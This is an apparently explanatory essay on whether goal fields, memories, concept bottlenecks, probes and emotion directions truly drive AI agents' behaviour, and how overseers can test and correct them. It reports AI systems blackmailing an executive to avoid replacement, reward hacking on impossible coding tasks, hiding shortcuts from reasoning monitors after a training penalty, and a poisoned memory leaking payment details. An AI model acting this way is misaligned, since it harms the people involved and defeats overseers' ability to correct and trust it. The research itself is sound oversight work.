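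An overseer who read the goal field of a model that didn't switch would have been as wrong as the overseer whose robot took its orders straight from the delivery queue. The robot's field never had any influence, but these models had followed the written goal at the start of the run. A test on a freshly started agent would have shown that the goal had influence, but not revealed that the agent's own history could later override it.

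Shen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *A GHOST in Long-Horizon Agents*, found a similar weakness in a more recent model, GPT-5.5, without anyone pressing it to misbehave. In one of their 103 scenarios, a user asks the agent to clean up an inbox but to get approval before it deletes anything. After a long stretch of unrelated conversation, the user asks it to resume and doesn't mention the rule again. The results for GPT-5.5 were:

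| Where the rule appears | Completed the task but broke the rule |
|---|---|
| Short history, repeated in the latest request | 1.0% |
| Short history, not repeated | 1.0% |
| Long history, repeated in the latest request | 1.0% |
| Long history, not repeated | 12.4% |

The long histories contained only about 6,000 tokens, or roughly 4,500 words, well within what GPT-5.5 can take in at once. The rule was in the prompt in every case, so the improvement came from repeating it next to the request. This is encouraging for hand-specified variables, because a scaffold can put the current value in the latest part of the prompt at every step. But repeating everything may not be best. *Remember When It Matters* (2026) found that reminders help when they bring back something the agent saw earlier but no longer uses. On average, agents did better with a program that chose when to remind them, and of what,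 than with one that showed them the whole memory every time.

Even a failure rate of 1 per cent becomes serious for an agent that runs for months. If the chance of breaking a rule is at least ε at every opportunity, however well the agent has behaved so far, the chance of at least one violation in n opportunities is at least

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ

With ε at 0.01 and 100 opportunities, this comes to 63 per cent.

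### Measuring influence by changing one stored item

An overseer can measure how much a stored item influences her own agent by running it with and without the item. Srivastava (2026), in *Causal Intervention-Based Memory Selection for Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, has the model answer a question three times: with no memory, with one memory, and with an altered version of that memory. A program scores each answer from 0 to 1 and calculates two differences:

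utility = score with the memory − score with no memory

stability = score with the memory − score with the altered memory

Suppose the model scores 0.4 with no memory, 0.9 with the memory and 0.5 with the altered version. The utility is then 0.5 and the stability is 0.4. "Stability" is a misleading name, because the number goes up the more altering the memory worsens the answer. It is better read as a measure of how much the memory's exact content matters.

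Across 87 questions, average utility was +0.307 for memories that contained the answer, −0.009 for irrelevant ones and −0.033 for deliberately misleading ones. The method therefore clearly identified the useful memories but barely separated the misleading ones from the irrelevant ones. Srivastava's full system rejected every misleading memory, but it had access to labels identifying the harmful ones. Calculating the scores also requires the right answer, whereas an overseer who only wants to know whether a variable has influence can compare the actions directly.

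Removing an item is not enough to show that an agent uses the item's content. In *Large Language Model Agents Are Not Always Faithful Self-Evolvers*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied agents that store full records of past successes along with short lessons from experience. Replacing the full records with unrelated ones usually made the agents much worse, but replacing the lessons with unrelated text or meaningless symbols often changed little. In one system that stored only lessons, deleting them lowered success on all four kinds of web task, while filling the same space with symbols hardly lowered it, so the agent benefited from having some text there, largely regardless of its content.

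Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern in newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6. This may be partly because many of the lessons were vague. A specific entry like "laboratory access: revoked" could well have more influence. To find out, a tester should try both deleting the entry and changing it to "granted".

For an agent that takes many steps, the tester has to start both runs from the same point. *DriftGuard* (Pan, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves the agent's whole state just before an action and continues from there twice. One run keeps the stored memories unchanged, and in the other a language model rewrites a single memory to remove any suspect instruction. In the paper's example, an agent retrieves five memories while booking a flight. One looks suspicious but is harmless, while another looks routine but causes the agent to send the payment details to an attacker.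 Only changing the routine-looking memory prevents the theft, and a person reading the memories would probably not have guessed that.

This takes one extra run for every memory, and the runs get longer the more work the agent has left. Pan and colleagues consider that too slow for live use, so they use the replays to train a faster program that estimates each memory's effect. An overseer could test each of five named variables properly before deployment, but not each of thousands of stored memories.

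The tester also has to allow for chance. *ConMem* (2026) warns that a model's answers vary for reasons unrelated to the memory under test. Mouseli and Moayedi had the model make decisions from saved histories by picking its most likely next word each time. When they repeated some of these decisions with reasoning on, the model gave the same command in only 96 to 117 of 150 cases. A single pair of runs is therefore very weak evidence for a model that reasons, and the tester needs many runs of each version, including repeats in which nothing changes. She should also check whether the memory contains the same advice in more than one place. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) describes removing one of eight stored routines and leaving the rest of the file identical, but if another routine contained the same advice, the removal would show little effect.

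If a prompt contains a correct value, an overseer can infer that the model had the information. Before she predicts that the model will act on it, she needs to test that model with histories about as long as the real ones, including some that conflict with the value. She would have to repeat the tests for each new model.

### Checking the action in code

The file task has a safeguard that doesn't depend on the model. The command that moves a file fails if the file is locked, so none of the attempted moves counted as violations went through. The safeguard works even when the agent's note about the lock is outdated, because the program checks the lock itself.

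Shen and colleagues built a similar safeguard for rules that users state in conversation. A language model extracts each rule and stores it with the kinds of task and action it applies to. When a matching task comes up, the program adds the rule to the latest prompt. Before each action, ordinary code checks whether the agent has met the rule's conditions. If it hasn't, the program carries out the missing step, such as getting approval, or blocks the action. They tested the parts separately on a small model, Qwen3.5-4B, with long histories:

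| Protection | Completed safely | Completed but broke the rule |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.0% | 31.1% |
| Rule added to the prompt | 76.3% | 4.3% |
| Check in code | 77.1% | 2.1% |
| Both | 81.2% | 1.9% |

Adding the rule to the prompt removed most of the violations by itself, and the check in code removed slightly more. The agent also finished more tasks safely, so the protection wasn't simply stopping it from working. With both parts, GPT-5.5 had no violations, and its safe completions rose from 76 to 94 per cent. Since there were only 103 different scenarios, the true violation rate could be as high as about 3 per cent.

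The code check can only enforce rules that the language model has extracted correctly and matched to the task. That probably explains why Llama-3.1-8B still broke the rule in 7.2 per cent of runs with full protection. Rules a designer writes directly into the program avoid this problem, but they don't cover anything a user asks for later.

*The LLM Proposes, the Executive Disposes* (Arjmandi, 2026) gives code even more control. The language model can propose goals, beliefs and actions, but only the code can change the stored state. The code accepts a belief only if a prediction the model recorded before acting matches what happened. It also stores the current plan and shows it to the part of the agent that acts. In one puzzle game, agents with this stored plan never abandoned it, while agents without it departed from the reference plan at essentially every step.

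That comparison exaggerates the benefit, because the agents without the store were scored against a plan they couldn't see. Each version had only three runs, and the score was undefined in one of the runs without the store. The agents completed no levels in any of the project's 52 runs, even when they followed their plans faithfully.

Like the proofs about BDI agents, a check in code guarantees that a variable affects what the agent does, but not that the variable is accurate. A rule against trips that need more charge than the battery reading shows would not have stopped the delivery robot, because its battery table was outdated. A check also restricts only the actions it covers. A booking tool that refuses whenever laboratory access is "revoked" won't stop an agent that can email the porter and ask to be let in.

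Some variables are hard to check because they don't call for a specific action. Code can easily check whether a booking is permitted, but not whether the tone of a reply matches a mood of "calm". In Humanoid Agents, the closeness score barely affected how warmly the characters spoke, and no simple rule could have made their warmth match the score. A designer could have a second language model judge whether each reply fits the mood score, but that model might also fail to use the score.

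## What happens when a network is trained around named variables?

A language model can ignore a variable in its prompt because the prompt contains other text to act on. Engineers who train their own network can try to prevent this with a concept bottleneck, in which the network first turns its input into a list of named concepts and then makes its decision from that list alone. This is stricter than the design of the homeostatic learners, whose networks receive their need variables alongside their other inputs.

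### From image to concepts to decision

Suppose the delivery robot gets a new network for choosing its route. The first part, the concept encoder, turns each camera image into three numbers between 0 and 1, labelled "road wet", "people ahead" and "barrier down". The second part, the decision head, receives only these three numbers and picks a route. In symbols, with x for the image:

ĉ = g(x)

ŷ = f(ĉ)

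The hats mark the network's estimates, as opposed to the true concepts c and the right decision y. If the encoder misses a barrier, an overseer can set "barrier down" to 1, and the head will recompute the decision.

The designers choose the names, but they don't write a rule for filling in the values. They collect thousands of images that people have labelled with the true concepts, and the encoder learns from those. Often both parts learn together, and training minimises a combined loss:

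loss = λ × (error in the concepts) + (error in the decision)

The weight λ sets how much accurate concepts count compared with good decisions. Engineers can also train the two parts separately, with the encoder learning from labelled images and the head learning from the true labels. The head then has no influence on what the encoder learns.

Pang Wei Koh and colleagues published the first systematic study of the design in 2020, and most later work has also dealt with classifying images. The concepts might be features of a bird, such as wing colour, from which the network decides the species. An agent also needs concepts for the relative positions and movements of objects, because what it should do usually depends on them.

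### The Pong agent that followed the wrong paddle

*Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues, 2024) introduces SCoBots (Successive Concept Bottleneck agents), which play Atari video games using two layers of concepts. The first layer lists the objects on the screen with their positions, sizes and colours. The second applies fixed formulas to that list to calculate quantities such as the distance between two objects or the speed of one.

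A small neural network learns to play from these quantities by reinforcement learning. Another program then copies the network's behaviour into a decision tree, a flowchart of yes-or-no questions about named quantities. In a skiing game, one tree steers right if the left flag is more than 15 pixels from the player horizontally.

The trees roughly matched ordinary networks that played from the screen image on four of nine games and scored slightly better on the other five. The comparison slightly favors the trees, because Delfosse and colleagues removed concepts they considered unimportant and added extra rewards in some games. In the skiing game, trees with this help reached human scores, while ordinary networks and SCoBots without the help did worse than random play.

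In the most interesting result, from Pong, the tree of an agent trained without help moved its paddle according to its vertical distance from the enemy's paddle and largely ignored the ball. This worked because the enemy's paddle follows the ball with a small delay, so the correlation between the heights of that paddle and the ball is above 99 per cent. The ball also flickers on the screen, which may make the enemy's paddle more reliable to follow.

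To check this reading of the tree, Delfosse and colleagues made the enemy's paddle invisible but let it keep playing. The agent and the ordinary networks both fell to the level of random play. The ordinary networks had the same fault, but no one had noticed it. Researchers often inspect such networks with importance maps, which highlight the parts of an image that matter most to the decision. The maps for Pong highlighted the ball and both paddles, which looks sensible, but they could not show that the agent was using the enemy's paddle in place of the ball.

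All the named variables were accurate in this case. The fault was in the read step, so an overseer who watched only the positions of the ball and the paddles would have found nothing wrong. She needed the tree to see which positions the agent used. Hiding the paddle exposed the same fault in networks with no named variables, but someone had to think of that test, and the idea came from the tree.

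Delfosse and colleagues fixed this by deleting the enemy from the list of objects and training a new agent, which could play whether or not the enemy was visible. It won by hitting steep shots that were hard for the enemy to reach. The engineers of the robot that cuts across a playground could delete the time of day in the same way, if the robot doesn't need it for anything else.

In the game Kangaroo, a mother kangaroo is supposed to climb to the top floor and rescue her joey. Agents stayed at the bottom and punched monkeys, which earns more points. Deleting a concept would not have helped, because the agents had learned what the score rewarded. Delfosse and colleagues used the named positions to write an additional reward for getting closer to the joey, and the agents then completed the level.

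### Relaxing the conditions

These agents had unusually good information because a program read the objects directly from the game's memory, which made the positions almost perfect. Their decisions used no unnamed information from the image. The final policy was a tree, so people could follow how it used the concepts.

Delfosse and colleagues relaxed the first condition by hiding 5 per cent of the objects at random and shifting positions by a few pixels. Agents trained on this noisy list did about as well as before in every game except Kangaroo. But these agents made their decisions with the neural network, before any conversion into a tree, so the test doesn't show how well a readable policy performs with noisy input.

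In another test, they removed the second layer, so agents received only the objects, without ready-made distances or speeds. The trees got worse in six games, but the neural networks got noticeably worse in only one, because a network can calculate a distance from two positions by itself. A network that receives only named inputs can therefore still base its decisions on combinations that nobody named.

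Grandien, Delfosse and Kersting (2024), in *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents*, replaced the game's memory with a detector that learned to find objects in the image without labels. They also used a set of if-then rules in place of the tree. Their best rule sets had these average scores:

| Player | Pong | Boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Rules, true objects | 15.0 | 91.2 |
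| Rules, learned detector | 14.4 | 51.8 |
| Ordinary network, screen image | 16.4 | 90.3 |
| Human | 9.3 | 4.3 |

The learned detector reduced performance slightly in Pong and greatly in Boxing. Even the Pong result was fragile, because it came from the best of four configurations and the other three had negative scores. In a skiing game, the detector misclassified many trees as the player, so a variable called "player position" would often have held the position of a tree. Grandien and colleagues did not train an agent on that game.

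Rules extracted from a network can also perform much worse than the network itself. One Pong network scored 17.0, but the rule set made from it scored −15.8, close to the −20.7 of random play. An overseer who reads extracted rules should make sure that the rules themselves choose the robot's actions. If the network still chooses them, the rules may not describe how the robot will behave.

A list of objects also leaves things out. Delfosse and colleagues give the example of Ms. Pac-Man, where an agent has to find its way through a maze that the list doesn't describe. Designers can add concepts for the walls, or they can let the network pass on unnamed information. An encoder trained together with a decision head may start passing on such information whether or not the designers want it to.

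### How a concept can carry more than its name

Suppose the barrier is down, and the robot's encoder outputs 0.90 for "barrier down" when the playground gate is shut and 0.97 when it is open. Both values round to "yes", so the concept passes any ordinary test of accuracy. But the decision head can use the difference between them to send the robot on the shortcut across the playground whenever the gate is open. This is called leakage, and it means the overseer sees a correct statement about the barrier but not the information about the gate that the robot acted on.

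In *Leakage and Interpretability in Concept-Based Models*, Parisini, Chakraborti and colleagues (2025) produced leakage in a task with only two concepts, each true or false. The right answer was "yes" if at least one was true. When λ was very low, the values for the first concept were grouped mainly by the right answer, and much less by whether that concept was true.

They measure this by comparing how much the learned value reveals about the answer with how much the true concept does:

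leakage of concept i = I(ĉᵢ; y)/H(y) − I(cᵢ; y)/H(y), or 0 if this is negative

H(y) is the uncertainty about the answer, and I is the part of that uncertainty that disappears once the concept is known. If the two concepts are independent coin flips, knowing the true value of the first removes 38 per cent of the uncertainty. A learned value that fully determined the answer would remove all of it, so the leakage would be 1 − 0.38 = 0.62. A second, similar score measures how much the learned concepts reveal about each other.

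Checking the concepts' accuracy isn't enough to detect leakage. Parisini and colleagues compared two models that classified computer-generated pictures of simple shapes. Both had perfect scores, to three decimal places, on the concepts and on the final answers. The researchers then replaced every concept value with the true one. The first model did as well as a decision head trained on the true concepts from the start, but the second scored 67 percentage points lower than that head. Because the predicted concepts were already correct, the replacements only turned values like 0.97 into 1, which erased the extra information that the second model depended on.

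Missing concepts are one major cause of leakage. Parisini and colleagues give the example of a model that recommends cancer treatment from a biopsy, using concepts such as how aggressive the tumour looks. The right treatment also depends on whether the cancer has spread, which is not among the concepts. In training, the model may learn to encode signs of spread in the value for aggressiveness. A doctor who corrects that value could then change the recommendation for reasons unrelated to the tumour's aggressiveness. When the researchers removed concepts from complete lists, leakage increased in 14 of the 15 types of model they tested.

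Leakage also depends on how much information a variable can hold. A number between 0 and 1 can hold more than a yes or a no, and an unlimited score leaked more in their tests. Concept embedding models go further and represent each concept with a list of numbers. In an earlier experiment that Parisini and colleagues cite, researchers removed up to 90 per cent of the concepts from such a model for bird species, and its accuracy hardly changed. The model was therefore not relying mainly on the named concepts to identify the birds.

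Raising λ reduced leakage in simpler models, but never to zero, and training began to fail when λ was too high. Making the decision head easier to read could increase leakage. A linear head multiplies each concept by a weight and adds the results, so people can see what counts for and against a decision. But it can't represent a rule such as "exactly one of these two is true". If the task needs such a rule, training tends to build it into the encoder, where it distorts the concepts. Leakage rose in 7 of 9 types of model when the head was too simple for the task.

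Designers can check for two of these causes before they build the model. Parisini and colleagues recommend training several classifiers, from simple to complex, on the true concepts alone. If none makes good decisions, the list of concepts is incomplete. If only the complex ones do, a linear head will probably cause leakage.

Researchers disagree about whether rounding each concept to 0 or 1 prevents leakage. Parisini and colleagues say that it does if the encoder and the head learn separately. Makonnen, Vandenhirtz and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Leakage in Concept-Based Methods*, cite earlier work in which rounded concepts still leaked, though less. Their own measure is the information that the learned concepts provide about the answer when the true concepts are already known:

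I(y; ĉ | c) = H(y | c) − H(y | ĉ, c)

Part of the disagreement may come from how leakage is defined. Suppose an encoder trained only to recognise barriers sometimes mistakes a hedge for one, and most hedges on campus are beside the playground. A false "barrier down" is then a clue that the robot is near the playground. The measure used by Makonnen and colleagues counts this as leakage, because the true concept doesn't contain that clue. The score used by Parisini and colleagues would usually be zero, because mistakes tend to make a concept less informative overall.

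Makonnen and colleagues tested their measure on artificial data with known amounts of added leakage. The estimates mostly rose and fell as they should, but some were negative, which the real quantity cannot be. A score near zero therefore does not prove that nothing has leaked.

### Was there ever a bottleneck?

Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, argue that leakage follows from how engineers train these models. The training loss requires each variable to contain its concept but doesn't penalise the variable for containing anything else. A single variable could even encode the entire image and still satisfy the requirement, as long as the concept could be recovered from it.

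This also makes it unclear what value an overseer should enter when she corrects a concept. In many models the variable is a score with no limits, so complete certainty would correspond to infinity. Engineers commonly enter the 95th percentile of the model's normal scores for "yes" and the 5th percentile for "no". If the old score also carried leaked information, overwriting it erases that information too.

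Almudévar and colleagues added a penalty to the training loss for any difference between a variable and a standard value set by its concept. With a target of 3 for "yes", for example, an encoder that outputs 3.4 for one barrier and 2.7 for another pays for both differences, so it has less room to encode anything about the gate. They then measured how much the variables revealed about features that were missing from the list of concepts. The first two sets of images below show simple scenes, and the others are photographs of common objects and animals, of birds, and of animals:

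| Images | Leakage, ordinary | Leakage, strong penalty | Accuracy, ordinary | Accuracy, strong penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPI3D | 28.1% | 0.0% | 99.9% | 24.9% |
| Shapes3D | 18.1% | 0.0% | 100.0% | 30.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5% | 17.6% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| CUB | 3.8% | 2.4% | 77.6% | 73.5% |
| AwA2 | 1.4% | 0.7% | 91.1% | 88.7% |

The first two rows strongly support the argument. The ordinary models identified an object's shape almost perfectly, but accuracy collapsed when the concepts could carry only the information their names describe. The named concepts had contributed very little to the ordinary models' decisions. Two other designs that restrict what reaches the decision head had similarly low accuracy on these images, so the collapse was not just a side effect of this penalty.

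The results on photographs are less conclusive. Accuracy fell by only a few points, but on CIFAR-10 the leakage hardly fell either, so this doesn't show that a real bottleneck would reduce accuracy only slightly. A weaker penalty gave a more worrying result on Shapes3D, where measured leakage was just 2.5 per cent and accuracy was still 100 per cent. The measurement covered the colours of the floor and walls, which were missing from the concepts, but not the shape, which the model had to name. An overseer who tested for the wrong information could therefore get a reassuring score.

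### The case for allowing some leakage

Engineers won't use a strict bottleneck if it makes the model useless. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) argues that lists of concepts are nearly always incomplete in practice, and that models should be allowed to use what the lists leave out. The aim should be to control this leakage so that people can still correct the concepts.

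The main example is a model that identifies birds from 22 named concepts and 500 additional numbers with no assigned meaning. These additional numbers, called a residual, let information bypass the named concepts. The model identified 73 per cent of the birds correctly, compared with 48 per cent for a model that used only the named concepts. The two models predicted the concepts about equally well.

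Espinosa Zarlenga calls leakage benign if it meets two conditions. Sufficiency means that the residual contains all the information relevant to the decision that the named concepts lack. Localisation means that a concept's contribution to the decision is found in its own variable and not spread through the residual. To encourage both, the training loss includes the model's error after someone has set every concept to its true value, which penalises the decision head for responding badly to corrections.

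The additional loss worked well in this example, and correcting concepts made the model more accurate. The loss also changed how the decision head used the concepts. For each species, Espinosa Zarlenga compared the five inputs with the largest weights in this model to the top five in the strict model. On average, 4.3 of the five matched, about as many as between two strict models with different random starting points. Without the additional loss, only 2.0 matched.

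Espinosa Zarlenga also experimented with an ordinary network that had no concept labels for its internal values. He assigned 22 of its units to concepts and, during training, penalised the errors the network made when those units were set to the true concept values. The units came to track their concepts fairly well, and setting them improved the network's decisions. Activation steering, by contrast, changes the activations of a network that was not trained to respond to such changes.

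Espinosa Zarlenga argues that a partial explanation is still useful, and that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either if concepts are missing. This confuses the reasons a bird belongs to its species with the reasons a model gave its answer. The 22 concepts can't explain the first, but they account for everything the strict model used to reach its answer, even when the answer is wrong. With the leaky model, an overseer can't tell from the concepts whether a particular answer came from them or from the other 500 numbers.

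The paper also sets aside the danger that a model will use leaked information as a shortcut, on the grounds that all neural networks have this problem. That is reasonable when defending concept models against other networks, but this danger is the central problem for anyone supervising the delivery robot, because information about the open playground gate would be somewhere in the residual.

### When a true correction makes the decision worse

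The robot's overseer might accept a residual if she could at least rely on her corrections. Suppose a network counts the obstacles on a path by adding a named concept c, which is 1 if there is a bollard, to a residual z. There is one obstacle, a bollard, so the true c is 1 and the right total is 1. The encoder misses the bollard and sets c to 0, but the residual has picked it up, so z is 1:

| | c | z | Total | Right total | Squared error |
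|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| After the correction | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

The overseer has entered a true value, but the network now counts the bollard twice. This happens because the residual had been compensating for the encoder's mistake and did not change when she corrected that mistake.

Verghese, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-Based Models*, call this intervention harm. They define the harm from correcting a set of concepts S as

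η(S) = R(S) − R(∅)

R(S) is the model's average error after someone sets the concepts in S to their true values and leaves the residual alone, and R(∅) is its average error with no corrections. A positive η means that the corrections made the model worse.

By their Theorem 1, corrections can raise a model's average error by any chosen amount even when the model satisfies localisation exactly and comes arbitrarily close to sufficiency, the two conditions for benign leakage.

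The proof constructs such a model. A named concept C and an unnamed factor U are each 0 or 1, like two coin flips, and the right answer is C + bU. With b = 10, the possible answers are 0, 1, 10 and 11. The encoder gets C wrong in a small fraction of cases, say 1 per cent. The residual stores 0 if U equals the encoder's estimate of C, and 1 if the two differ. The decision head works out U by comparing the residual with that estimate.

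Suppose C is 1 and U is 0, but the encoder estimates that C is 0. The residual is 0 because the estimate equals U. The head correctly infers that U is 0 and outputs 0. The right answer is 1, so the squared error is 1. The overseer then corrects the concept to 1. The residual still indicates that U equals the concept, so the head infers that U is also 1 and outputs 11, which raises the squared error to 100. Over all cases, the average squared error rises from 0.01 to 1.

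The theorem shows that serious harm is possible, but not that it is common. The phrase "any chosen amount" also sounds worse than it is, because the proof gets larger errors by increasing b, which also spreads out the right answers. In the example, the average error rises by only about 4 per cent of the variance of the right answers, because 99 per cent of the cases needed no correction. In the other 1 per cent, each correction multiplied the squared error by 100.

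Verghese and colleagues measured how often corrections do harm in trained models, using photographs of 200 bird species. They made 80 lists of 50 concepts and trained models that included a residual on each list. They then corrected the concepts one at a time, in 512 random orders, and recorded the error after every correction. Models trained without any special loss had a higher average error after all 50 corrections than before the first.

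Adding the loss that Espinosa Zarlenga recommends solved that problem, and the models were slightly better after all 50 corrections. But in 91.2 per cent of the correction orders, the model was at some point worse than with no corrections. This matters because an overseer is much more likely to correct three concepts than fifty. Correcting only some concepts can also produce combinations that never occurred in training, such as a bird with black wings and no dark colours.

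Their remedy is a second addition to the training loss. During training, a program picks a random set of concepts to correct, then corrects one more, and penalises the model if the error rises:

penalty = max(0, error after the extra correction − error before it)

If the error rises from 0.30 to 0.35, the penalty is 0.05, and if the error falls, there is no penalty. Training can reduce the penalty by changing the residual and the decision head, but the researchers prevented it from directly changing the encoder's concept values. Otherwise the model could have made corrections safer by predicting the concepts less accurately.

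With both additions, the share of orders with a harmful point fell from 91.2 to 51.4 per cent, and the worst harm at any point fell by 93 per cent on average. Accuracy in naming the species stayed at about 78 per cent. Harm was greater when the list of concepts left out more of what the task needed, both in this experiment and in those with artificial data.

The researchers counted even a minute rise in error as harmful, so the remaining 51.4 per cent does not mean that serious harm was common. Even before they added the penalty, the average worst harm was small, equivalent to lowering the probability that the model gave to the right species by about half a per cent. Averages over all the test photographs could, however, hide a few birds for which a correction did real damage.

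The theorem doesn't refute the whole defence of leakage. Espinosa Zarlenga had already accepted that no property of the concept variables can guarantee useful corrections, because the result also depends on the decision head. The new penalty trains the head for the corrections people are likely to make and leaves the residual in place, so the model becomes safer to steer but its decisions are no easier to audit.

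These studies of leakage and harmful corrections used single images or rows of data, and none tested an agent. A robot's encoder would produce a new value for "barrier down" with every camera frame, so the overseer would have to keep her correction in place while the residual kept changing. None of the studies measured whether this makes a correction more or less likely to do harm.

### Penalising what a model writes

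People can read a language model's written reasoning much as they read named variables, but training can change how much it reveals. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Google, October 2026) describes a training run in which a penalty for taking shortcuts was accidentally applied to a model's written reasoning. The shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61 per cent, but the share of shortcuts that it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 per cent.

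Anyone who counted shortcuts by reading the reasoning would have concluded that the training had been very successful. Google cites the incident to illustrate why it does not penalise what its models write in their reasoning. The incident was an accident in one training run, so it doesn't show how large the effect would be elsewhere.

This pressure differed from the one that causes leakage. Training penalises a concept encoder for describing the barrier wrongly, so its concepts usually stay accurate even when they carry extra information. The penalty on reasoning penalised the model for describing a shortcut truthfully, and the model could avoid the penalty by taking the shortcut without mentioning it in the text. If the university wants to train its robot to stay off the playground, it should penalise the robot when its position sensor places it inside the fence, not when it reports in its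 log that it was there.

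## Can latent states be read and changed as well as named variables?

Engineers can learn what a network represents without training it around named variables. They can record the activations of an existing network, look for a pattern that varies with a quantity of interest, and change that pattern to see whether the network behaves differently. Researchers have done this with moods such as calm and desperation in language models.

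### Finding a direction and pushing along it

Suppose the university wants to know whether the delivery robot's steering network keeps track of the battery. An engineer can train a probe, a small program that predicts a chosen quantity from the activations. She records the activations on a few thousand trips, measures the true charge each time with a good meter, and fits a weight to every activation. If the network had only two activations, h₁ and h₂, the probe might be:

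estimated charge = 80h₁ − 60h₂ + 50

With h₁ at 0.7 and h₂ at 0.5, the estimate is 76 per cent.

She can also compute a direction from contrasting examples. If the activations average (0.2, 0.9) when the battery is nearly flat and (0.8, 0.3) when it is full, subtracting the second from the first gives the direction d = (−0.6, 0.6). Activation steering means adding a multiple of such a direction to the activations while the network runs:

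h′ = h + αd

Setting α to 0.5 moves the activations from (0.7, 0.5) to (0.4, 0.8) and lowers the probe's estimate from 76 to 34 per cent, although the battery's charge hasn't changed. If the rest of the network uses this pattern, the robot should now behave as though it had less charge, perhaps by turning towards its dock.

The robot might also carry straight on, because a probe can accurately decode information that never affects the network's actions. The probe may also have found something that only correlates with the charge, such as the distance driven since the last visit to the dock, in which case it will fail when someone swaps the battery pack. In the file-moving experiments by Mouseli and Moayedi, a language model's answer about a lock and its decision to move the file depended on different parts of the prompt, so a probe that predicts the answer may not predict the decision.

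Steering is a better test of influence. However, a large enough change to the activations in almost any direction will disrupt a network, so the engineer should also try random directions with changes of the same size. Even if the chosen direction has an effect that the random ones don't, the activations may never move that far in normal use.

### Emotion directions in Claude Sonnet 4.5

In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues at Anthropic (2026) applied the contrast method to one of the company's own language models, Claude Sonnet 4.5. For each of 171 emotion words, they had the model write 1,200 short stories in which a character felt that emotion. They averaged the model's activations over the stories for each emotion and subtracted the average over all the emotions. They then removed patterns that were also prominent in emotionally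 neutral text.

Several checks support the labels. The "desperate" direction makes the model more likely to write words such as "urgent" and "bankrupt". The directions also respond to meaning, not just to emotional words. In one test, a user feels great after taking Tylenol and asks for help getting more. Raising the dose in the message from 1,000 to a dangerous 8,000 milligrams increased the "terrified" reading in the later layers, although the user still sounded cheerful.

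To find out whether the model uses these directions, Sofroniew and colleagues had it choose between activities, two at a time, from a list of 64, and turned the choices into Elo scores, the rating system used in chess. Activities that activated "blissful" tended to score high (a correlation of 0.71), and those that activated "hostile" tended to score low (−0.74). They then steered the model while it read about half of the activities. Adding "blissful" raised those activities' scores by 212 points on average, and adding "hostile" lowered them by 303. On the usual Elo scale, an activity previously chosen half the time would then be chosen about 77 per cent of the time with "blissful" and 15 per cent with "hostile". Across 35 emotions, the directions that best predicted the model's preferences also changed them most, which a probe alone could not have shown.

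The readings differ from a mood variable more than their names suggest. A scaffold's mood score belongs to one agent and lasts until something updates it, whereas these directions track whatever emotion matters for the next few words, whether it is the user's, a fictional character's or the model's own. In one transcript, the reading for "desperate" jumped when the model read an email from an executive begging a colleague to keep his affair secret. An alarm set at that level would have wrongly attributed the executive's desperation to the agent.

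Where an overseer takes the reading therefore matters. In eight test conversations, the reading at the last position before the model's reply predicted the reply's emotional tone better (a correlation of 0.87) than the reading at the end of the user's message did (0.59).

Sofroniew and colleagues also looked for a lasting mood in the model. They trained a probe on dialogues in which characters expressed an emotion, hid it, or talked about something else. The probe chose among 15 emotions and was right in 39 to 83 per cent of cases, depending on the type of dialogue, compared with 6.7 per cent for guessing. But in ordinary documents, the passages with the strongest readings had little discernible emotional content. The probe had probably learned quirks of its training dialogues. An overseer who saw only its test scores could have mistaken it for a working measure of mood. The model may still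 store a lasting mood in a form that this kind of probe can't detect, or look up earlier emotions in the conversation when needed.

### Turning desperation up and down

Sofroniew and colleagues then steered the model in tests of misconduct. In one, the model acts as an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns that another AI system will soon replace it, and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. The test measures how often the model blackmails him.

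In another set of tests, the model has to write programs, but no honest solution can pass the checks. In one task, the program has to add up 100,000 numbers in a ten-thousandth of a second, about five times faster than Python's built-in function. The model can say that this is impossible, or it can cheat by noticing that the numbers in the test lists are evenly spaced and using a shortcut formula. Researchers call this kind of cheating reward hacking. One solution that used the shortcut checked only ten of the numbers for even spacing, so it would give wrong answers on many other lists.

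A strength of 0.05 is a push equal to 5 per cent of the activations' usual size:

| Steering | Blackmail | Reward hacking on the adding task |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22% | 30% |
| Desperate, +0.05 | 72% | 100% |
| Desperate, −0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, +0.05 | 0% | 0% |
| Calm, −0.05 | 66% | 100% |

Across seven impossible programming tasks, reward hacking rose from about 5 per cent with desperation steered to −0.1 to about 70 per cent at +0.1. Suppressing calm led to a rate of about 65 per cent, while strongly increasing it led to a rate close to 10 per cent. If steering had simply damaged the model, it would be surprising for steering in opposite directions to have opposite effects.

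When the researchers added desperation, the model cheated on the adding task, but its writing showed no sign of desperation. It worked through the problem in an even tone and described its shortcut as an insight. An overseer who read only the transcripts would have missed the state that had made cheating more likely. Suppressing calm was easier to spot, because the model began writing in capitals and asked itself whether it was supposed to cheat.

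Without the transcripts, a lower blackmail rate can be mistaken for better behavior. With calm at −0.1, the model often emailed the whole company about the affair, which the test does not count as blackmail. With anger, blackmail peaked at a strength of about 0.025 and fell at higher strengths, apparently because the model exposed the executive at once and so lost its leverage.

The results also count against storing mood as a single number from unpleasant to pleasant, as some scaffolds do. Adding happiness and adding sadness both reduced blackmail, while removing nervousness increased it and left the model with fewer moral reservations.

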